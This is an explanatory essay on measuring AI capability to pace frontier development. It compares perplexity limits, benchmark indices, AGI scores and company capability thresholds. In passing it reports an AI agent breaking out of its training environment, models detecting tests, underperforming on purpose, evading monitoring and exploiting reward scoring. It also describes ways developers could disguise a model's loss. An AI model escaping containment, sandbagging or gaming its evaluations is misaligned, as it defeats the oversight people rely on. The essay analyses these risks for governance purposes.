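*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. They would then set another limit and milestone.

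Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. He expects this and other common methods of checking models to become less reliable as loss falls. He also expects models to detect more often when they are being tested. Under the proposal, developers would use perplexity to decide when to stop and progress in monitoring to decide when to continue. Separately, he wants developers to agree, before anyone uses the next generation of models, on how to evaluate those models and how to attack one another's arguments that they are safe.

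Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, or whether anyone is testing for them. Supporters of an overall measure see this as a reason to adopt one. A test for help with biological weapons can detect only that danger, whereas a limit on general ability would also apply to dangers that nobody has thought of. A limit on perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because perplexity would reflect improvements in training methods, even those made by AI systems, as well as larger training runs. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

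The same ignorance makes it hard to decide where to set the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. People linked a loss of 0.76 with new mathematics only after a model had reached it.

Pachocki acknowledges four problems, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*:

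- Companies can't easily compare their figures with one another's.
- A perplexity score has no direct connection to the tests that developers act on, such as whether a model can break into a computer network.
- Perplexity leaves out any progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible.

Loss can't fall below a certain floor because some of what people write is unpredictable. No model can always predict whether a programmer will name a variable "total" or "sum". How much a fall in loss means depends on where this floor is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 17% if it is 0.30.

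### Limits relative to people

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

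*People must remain in control of the future* says that OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment. The essay calls for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. But it does not propose a value for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in a comment of the same name as the essay, called the principle a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, but a company cannot break the limit until it has a value.

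Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Unlike IQ, it has no human reference point. By perplexity alone, AI overtook people years ago. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, which could not do any office job.

An earlier project did connect loss with human performance. In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI asked how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. If the judge knows exactly how likely each text is under both sources, the average number of tokens needed is roughly

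k = ln(odds) / (L − H)

Here L is the model's loss on human text, H is the lowest possible loss, and "odds" is how confident the judge wants to be. For odds of 100 to 1, an ideal judge needs about 46 tokens to tell the model's text from human text if the model's loss is 0.1 above H, 460 if it is 0.01 above, and 4,600, about the length of a short scientific paper, if it is 0.001 above. Real judges are less efficient and would need more text.

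Barnett and Besiroglu reasoned that a model could do much of human scientists' work if it could write whole papers that nobody could distinguish from theirs. They then used known relationships between computing power and loss to estimate how much computing power would be enough to train such a model. They treated the result as an upper bound, since a model might be able to do the work without imitating people so closely.

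The approach converts an abstract loss into the length of text over which a model can pass as a person. But it depends heavily on H, the unknown floor on Pachocki's list. It also can't measure how far a model is above people, because k is already infinite for a model that imitates human writing perfectly. A limit on how much smarter than people AI may become would need a scale that continues beyond that point.

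### A capability index built from benchmarks

An alternative to loss is to measure finished models by their results on many tests. The best-known capability index that does this is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI bases on the method of Ho and colleagues. It applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It uses the share of questions each model gets right on each benchmark to estimate the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes.

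This makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88%. On a harder benchmark, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%. If both slopes are 1, B is two units above A and C is two units above B, so C is four units above A. Old and new models can therefore stay on the same scale even after the new ones get nearly everything right on the old benchmarks.

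Epoch then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scores look like IQs, but no person has been scored on this scale. In Epoch's data, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. Models without this training have improved by only 6 points a year. People disagree about whether a 14-point gain means the same thing at every level of the scale.

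Anthropic introduced its own version of the index when evaluating a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic adds internal benchmarks to the public ones and can place a model on the scale using whichever benchmarks the model has been tested on.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

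Most importantly, loss leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning. The table below shows Kaplan's figures, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and adds Epoch's scores for the same models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

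GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1, a reasoning model, scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index, which is about a year of progress at the recent rate. The problem with limiting AI by loss is even clearer with GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less, so a minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI and used his own company's index, but Epoch's scores for the four OpenAI models are all within two points of his. Epoch's scores are not a fully independent check, because the two indices share a method and some benchmarks, but a difference of 15 points is much larger than any gap between their scores.

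Loss ranks models much better when none of them has had reasoning training. Epoch scores GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) at 113, GPT-4 at 126, GPT-4o at 129 and GPT-4.5 at 138. Their losses fall in the same order, from 0.99 to 0.876. So loss seems to rank models well only when they have had similar post-training. Pachocki's proposal mentions "other measurements", and he lists progress outside pretraining among its problems, so he and Kaplan disagree less about the facts than about how central perplexity should be.

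### Ways around a limit on loss

Kaplan also objected that developers can change a model's loss without changing what the model can do. Under a limit on loss, a developer would want the base model to look worse than it is, whereas people usually cheat on benchmarks by making a model look better.

Larsen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would assign Z a probability of zero, and since −ln(0) is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but subtler ones would be harder to find. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and also briefly train the model themselves to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. Even then, auditors may not be able to tell whether an unusual training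 method is cheating or a real innovation.

Two honest companies can also get different numbers because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. Another splits the same word into two tokens and gives each about 71%. The whole word still has a probability of 50%, but the loss per token is only 0.35. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison of loss per token would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Several OpenAI researchers replied, correctly, that this is easy to fix. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens corrects for the difference.

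A harder problem to fix is that each company tests its models on its own private code, which may be more or less predictable than a competitor's. Kaplan therefore thinks outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their values. Larsen and colleagues believe a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test text. The text would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on it, and someone would have to run the test on base models that companies don't normally let outsiders use.

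Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers who obeyed the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief). Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so a model can learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring or to hide behaviour that would lower its score. Pretraining gives a model less opportunity to do this, because its predictions don't affect the text it has to predict. If Kaplan is right, a limit on loss could make the most capable models harder to trust while barely slowing their development.

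### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov roughly estimated the slowdown. He collected 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of each one's base model, correcting for differences in tokens. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date.

When two models had the same loss, one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the usual pace continued at a fixed loss (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). On these figures, a limit on loss would roughly halve the speed of AI progress.

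That is a much larger effect than the example of GPT-4o and o1 might suggest, but Ivanov warns that it may not carry over to the leading companies' models. His models also come from a period when developers could improve pretraining and post-training freely. Under a limit, they would move people and computing power into post-training, which could then advance faster. OpenAI's history is less encouraging, since its best models gained 27 points on Epoch's index between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 with almost no change in loss.

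A limit might also only delay progress. Researchers would keep finding better ways to pretrain models but could not use them at full scale. Larsen and colleagues call this accumulated knowledge an overhang. If the companies lifted the limit, or one of them broke it, AI capabilities could jump quickly. A spy could steal the methods and give them to a developer who had never agreed to the limit. Larsen and colleagues also think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build even smarter systems despite the limit.

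They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it. They argue that time gained now has value even if some of the delayed progress is made up later, and that companies that had agreed on one limit could add others. In their view, an incomplete limit is better than none unless it replaces a better one. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks better limits are available. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use, or delay the use of new models, than prohibit models above a certain ability.

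### Several measures instead of one

Four days before Kaplan's reply, Don't Worry About the Vase had complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability to perplexity but hadn't named a concrete alternative. In his reply, Kaplan proposed combining measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data on all three with OpenAI and other developers. He also raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, a check that neither OpenAI essay includes.

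Kaplan most wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems while people lose track of what is happening. The choice of measures follows from this concern. Overall capability is only indirect evidence of how close this scenario is. One model could score 160 on an index and contribute little to research because it can't manage long projects, while another could score 150 and run most of a laboratory. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also argued that the share of development work done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

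Kaplan's proposal still includes an overall measure, an index of general capability, but the index has weaknesses as a limit. A developer can track loss during pretraining, but it needs a working model to run the dozens of benchmarks in the index. It could also train the model to do badly on those benchmarks, just as it could inflate the loss.

Stein-Perlman's deepest doubt is about the milestones and would apply whatever number the companies used. Pachocki's plan allows development to resume once people can monitor AI well enough. Resuming would require strong evidence that the monitoring works on models more capable than any it has been tried on, and Stein-Perlman thinks nobody knows how to get such evidence or is likely to find out soon.

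## The view that ability is a profile and not a quantity

Perplexity and capability indices both rank AI systems in a single order, from weaker to stronger. Some critics think that no such order exists, that an AI system instead has a profile, meaning a separate level on each of many abilities, and that the question of whether it is smarter than a person often has no answer.

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) took the strongest version of this position, calling "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He traced the concept to the habit of drawing intelligence as a line, with a small animal at one end, a genius near the other and room beyond for machines. He compared this line to the old idea of a ladder of evolution from fish up to humans, which is a myth because every species alive today has been evolving for equally long.

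Kelly's best evidence comes from animals. If intelligence were one quantity, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by it, but no existing measurement lets us do this. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly thought machines were similar. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic and useless for nearly everything else. He expected future AI systems to be "extra-human", thinking in new ways that are different from ours but not superior.

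Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom's use of the same kind of single scale. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes AI as starting far below a human baseline, reaching it, then matching all of humanity combined and going far beyond that. This description requires a scale with one person at one point and the whole of humanity at another. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, also rejects a single dimension in Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024). He thinks people, fish and even bacteria are intelligent in their own ways.

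Kelly also argued that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. He predicted that no single system will ever do everything better than people. This is the weaker part of his essay, because an AI system can hand part of a job to another program and doesn't have to fit all its abilities into one small brain, as a squirrel does. For example, a language model connected to a chess engine plays chess as well as the engine does.

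### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general if it works for a wider range of both. But the possible goals and environments are practically endless, and there is no natural way to list them or to decide how much each should count. A chess program can't find its way to city hall, a self-driving car can't make a legal chess move, and people would fail at almost everything they tried to do in the deep sea.

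Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if someone lists tasks, gives each a weight and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another list, with other weights, that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar", because we know which abilities usually go together in people, and AI "strange", because it combines them in ways we don't expect. That makes both its failures and its successes easy to misread. Researchers can make an image-recognition program badly wrong about what a photograph shows by changing the photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this mistake only reveals a blind spot, though no child would make it and it might put the program below a child if intelligence were a single quantity. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes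 that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that such programs respond consistently to patterns in the images that people can't see.

High test scores prove little about an AI's general ability. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Columbia, 2025). GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and language models are especially good at recalling and applying what they have memorised. It tests much less of lawyers' daily work, such as preparing filings that have no single correct answer. A pass, like an IQ score, is therefore weaker evidence about a model's other skills than about a person's.

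The argument depends on how strongly different abilities are correlated across AI systems, which is an empirical question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single number loses a great deal of information to the extent that these correlations are weak. If a model that is better at mathematics were nearly always better at law and planning too, a single number would lose little information, however arbitrary its weights.

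### Turning a profile into a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) accepts that human thinking consists of many distinct abilities, but still combines them into a total score. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

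| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

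GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, but its uneven profile shows how much a total score depends on the weight given to each ability. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to give priority to breadth. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 25% and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 25%, GPT-5's total would rise to 82.5%. If the three kinds of memory had the large weights instead, it would fall to 37.5%. A company buying an office assistant might reasonably choose the first set of weights, while one that needs a system to learn on the job might choose the second.

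More testing would not show how much weight each ability should get. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) attributes the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence to conflicting values, and warns against treating political and social questions about AGI as technical ones. Even experts who don't use formulas weight some abilities more than others. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Axios that an AI smarter than an individual human would have to be better at completely new problems, which in effect gives that ability most of the weight.

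Evaluators must also choose how to combine the scores. Suppose one system scores 100, 100 and 0 on three abilities, and another scores 67, 67 and 66. The ordinary average is 66.7 for both. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is 0 for the first system and about 66.7 for the second.

Either method can be right, depending on the work. If the scores are success rates on three separate jobs, the two systems will complete the same number of jobs on average. But if the three jobs are steps in one project, and each step succeeds or fails independently, the first system never finishes the project and the second finishes it about 30% of the time.

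Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence is more like the single project. An AI that can't form lasting memories isn't general, he thinks, however good its mathematics. He therefore uses a family of averages

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s_n are the scores on n abilities. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lowering p makes weak abilities count for more, and as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati's own measure is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1.

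| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58% rather than 57%, a trivial difference compared with the effect of choosing another kind of average. GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI on the ordinary average but less than a quarter of the way there on Fourati's measure. Although Fourati's measure gives GPT-5 a lower score, it shows greater relative progress since GPT-4. GPT-5 scores more than three times as high as GPT-4 on that measure, and about twice as high on the ordinary average.

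The geometric mean of 16% should be 0, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. Fourati replaced zeros with one in a million so that a single zero wouldn't make the whole mean zero, but the result then depends heavily on scores near zero. If Hendrycks and colleagues had included an easier memory test and GPT-5 had scored 5% instead of 0, its geometric mean would be about 45%, while its ordinary average would rise by only half a point. In Stevens's terms, a geometric mean needs a true zero, and a model that fails every question on a test may still have some of the ability.

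Fourati supports his measure by comparing GPT-5's 24% with the model's similar scores of about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles designed to be unlike anything in a model's training data. This is weak evidence because ARC-AGI-2's designers chose how hard to make it, so the percentages have no common unit and could be close by coincidence. Fourati acknowledges that no single number, including his, can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends reporting the whole curve of averages.

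In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality, or how broadly and reliably a model performs, instead of intelligence. They note that two models can have the same average even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty and measure how spread out the successes are, counting a model with a smaller spread as more general. The result still depends on weights, because someone has to decide which tasks to include and how often each should appear. Generality also can't replace a measure of ability, because by their formula a system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is about 32 times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 10.

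### Machines larger than people

The best-known reply to this kind of argument is a parody published on 1 April 2017, a few weeks before Kelly's essay. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) purports to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It argues that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". A machine will always be larger on some of these measures and smaller on others (a footnote concedes that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions"), so the paper concludes that predictions of larger machines are "not even wrong".

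*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, argues that overall ability can still be compared when the gap is large enough. It may be unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about both Mozart and the shrew.

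The parody refutes the claim that a comparison is meaningless whenever it involves several dimensions, but it does not show that AI will be more like the jumbo jet than the snake. A jet is larger than a person in height, length, weight and volume, whereas GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories. Size is also easier to compare than intelligence, because people agree on the dimensions of a physical object.

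### Better at everything

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly with an example from baseball in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post for Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP). Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the position than Felten because they are far better at all of these skills. Similarly, even if intelligence has many dimensions, one system could be more intelligent than another by being superior in all of them.

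Kelly himself predicts that no machine will ever do everything better than people. In doing so, he describes a way of being smarter than humans that makes sense, although he doubts that it will happen.

Felten's point can be made exact. Let a_i and b_i be the levels of systems A and B on ability i. If a_i is at least as high as b_i for every ability, and higher for at least one, then

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_n a_n > w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w_n b_n

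for every set of positive weights w₁ to w_n. The geometric mean and Fourati's other averages can't put A behind B either. The comparison doesn't even need a unit, since stretching the scale for any ability leaves A at least level on it. Ordinal scales are enough. A system that is better than people at everything relevant is therefore superhuman without any overall scale of intelligence.

When an AI is better at some abilities and a person is better at others, which of them scores higher overall depends on how the abilities are weighted. Suppose an AI scores 90 for reasoning and 30 for memory, and a person scores 50 for both. The AI scores higher overall if reasoning gets more than a third of the weight, and the person does if it gets less. In any such case, some choice of positive weights will put the AI first and another will put the person first. The threshold also depends on the tests'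 scales. If a different memory test put the person 40 points ahead instead of 20, reasoning would need more than half the weight for the AI to stay ahead.

Ability profiles can cross to different degrees. If an AI were much better than people at 99 abilities and slightly worse at one, a person would score higher overall only if that one ability got nearly all the weight. Most people would call such an AI superhuman, even though a person would be better at a job that needed only that ability.

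Choosing what counts as "everything relevant" is also a decision about weights, because leaving an ability off the list gives it a weight of zero. One reader of Felten's post objected that we know the skills of a centre fielder much better than we know the components of intelligence. This is a good objection to any claim about intelligence in general, but a weaker one when the claim is about a specific job. The rules of baseball determine what a centre fielder must do, and the work of a software company determines much of what a programmer must do.

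Felten expected machines to overtake people gradually, in more and more dimensions, rather than at a single moment. If he is right, there may never be a day when AI is "at human level", because by the time a system matches people in the last dimension, it could be far beyond them in most of the others. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop, warns that anyone who waits for AI to act just like us before expecting superintelligence could be caught off guard.

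### Power instead of intelligence

An AI might not have to outperform humans at every ability to become dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, answer Davis's criticism in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that no single number captures intelligence and that gains in intelligence may not always turn into gains in power. But they reply that animal intelligence isn't a single number either, and there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees.

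Kelly's squirrel example illustrates the same point. Squirrels are better than people at remembering where they buried their food, so people don't surpass them in every ability, but that memory gives squirrels no influence over whether people cut down the forest. An AI with some clear weaknesses could likewise have a decisive advantage over people if its strengths were the ones that mattered.

The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show how large such an advantage would have to be to make an AI dangerous, or which abilities it would have to be in. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think nobody can know beforehand what level of ability would be dangerous. Individual ability also doesn't fully explain human dominance. One person alone in a forest with no tools has little power over chimpanzees. People dominate because millions of them cooperate and build on what earlier generations learned.

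Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", partly because nobody can measure intelligence across species on a one-dimensional scale. Their argument centres on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", because they think power is what matters for AI's effects on the world. People have gained enormous power through technology without any comparable change in their brains. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

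Garfinkel and colleagues had mocked an argument of this form eight years earlier. They wrote that no machine could be larger than that same machine and a human together, so it makes no sense to imagine machines larger than humans. The parody is a little unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who are asking who would win a struggle for control. In such a struggle people would have other AI systems, armies and the ability to cut off the electricity, so it would be a mistake to compare the AI with one unaided person.

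People working with AI are stronger than AI alone only if the people contribute something and the AI works for them. A person now adds little to a top chess program, and an AI working against its users would not add its abilities to theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can and should keep AI as a tool under their control. Their reassurance therefore depends on people keeping that control, which no definition of intelligence can guarantee.

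Separating power from intelligence also makes high test scores less alarming. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* that if intelligence meant power, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since physicists don't run the world. An AI that made great discoveries in physics might therefore have no particular talent for gaining power. But an AI with mediocre scores in mathematics could also be very good at manipulating people.

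The profile view poses the biggest problem for limits on overall ability. Suppose a law had banned every system with an AGI score above 50%. Even if regulators agreed on what GPT-5 could do, they would have banned it if they used the ordinary average, which gives 57%, and allowed it if they used Fourati's measure, which gives 24%.

Fourati's measure is the stricter test of general intelligence, but a safety limit based on it could be more lenient, because it lowers a system's score for every serious weakness, and a person who wants to misuse the system can often make up for a weakness. Someone planning a cyberattack with a model that forgets everything between sessions could keep notes and paste them into each new session. The model's memory score of zero would still lower its overall score, even though it would be just as skilled at breaking into networks.

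## Tying danger to particular abilities

If one strong ability is enough to make a model dangerous, an average over many abilities is a poor measure of the danger. Some researchers therefore don't use an overall score. They describe a way AI could cause a catastrophe and work out which ability the AI would need. They then set a capability threshold, a level of that ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards or stop.

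Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gave an early account of this approach for Carnegie, an American think tank. He called such abilities tripwires because a model reaching one would trigger its developer's earlier promise to have certain safeguards in place or delay the model.

### From a route to harm to a threshold

Karnofsky's clearest example is biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make a biological weapon and few want to, so hardly anyone has both the expertise and the desire. An expert might be able to guide a novice remotely by exchanging messages and pictures. If an AI model could do the same, everyone with access to it would have an expert adviser.

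Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in 100,000 has the expertise to cause mass death, one in a million wants to, and the two are unrelated. Among 8.2 billion people, the expected number with both the expertise and the desire is 0.08. If AI gave the expertise to a tenth of humanity, that number would be 820. The AI in this example is no better than existing experts, so a measure of how far it exceeds human ability would not show the danger.

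Karnofsky included an ability only if it might arrive fairly soon, could do enormous damage, and would take difficult safeguards to contain. He looked for a real chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. AI that helps with fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents. He ended up with six tripwires:

- helping a non-expert make and release a chemical or biological weapon
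- helping a state with moderate resources develop far more damaging weapons of these kinds
- raising such a state's hacking ability to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective
- automating AI research, or greatly accelerating it

He was less sure about the two hacking tripwires. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, but many years pass without anything comparable, and AI may help defenders as much as attackers.

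Karnofsky paired the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run. For the first tripwire, novices would attempt safe laboratory tasks about as difficult as making a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. The difference in success between the two groups is the model's uplift, or how much it improves a person's chance of completing a task. Karnofsky thought developers should act as though a model that did well had the dangerous ability, even though it might still be harmless in the real world, because there would be no better test left to run.

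Limit evals are slow and expensive, so developers mostly need cheaper tests. Karnofsky suggested designing these around abilities a model would need to pass the limit eval. For example, a model that can't identify the steps of a laboratory procedure can't guide a novice through it. Failing the cheaper test is therefore good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but passing is only weak evidence that the model has it.

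### Three companies' thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

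The table lists each company's main thresholds, with the words most open to interpretation in quotation marks. A zero-day exploit is a way of attacking a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain a weapon and use it | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat | Gives people with low to medium resources enough "uplift" to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
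| New biological weapons | Can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Critical: enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous" new threat, or completes the whole process without human help | No separate level |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates entire attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and use of "operationally relevant" flaws. Critical: develops zero-day exploits of every severity for "many" well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
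| Automated AI research | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. Critical: is a superhuman research agent, or cuts the time for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 | Has "substantially" accelerated AI progress, or can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |

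The companies disagree on which dangers deserve a threshold. A model could greatly help hackers without crossing any threshold in Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic has other rules on misuse. Google has an exploratory threshold for models' ability to manipulate people. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

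OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The blogger Zvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a framework like this covers only specific, named dangers. OpenAI does study some other dangers, such as models that deliberately do badly on tests, but it has set no thresholds for them. Supporters of a limit on overall ability see this gap as the main reason to prefer one.

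### What the thresholds compare AI with

Most of the thresholds for biological weapons and AI research are defined relative to humans. For known weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI compare a novice who has the model with one who doesn't. For new weapons, Anthropic compares the model with a scarce specialist. The research thresholds concern whether a model can replace researchers, assist them, or shorten the time that progress takes. OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks depend more on how well the target is protected and whether a person has to help.

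A comparison with people who don't have the model needs a fixed starting point. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by three percentage points over the previous model. No single release looks important, but after ten releases the chance has risen by 30 points. The companies avoid this problem by fixing their starting points in the past. OpenAI's starting point for biological weapons is the tools of 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons takes into account the best AI models of 2023.

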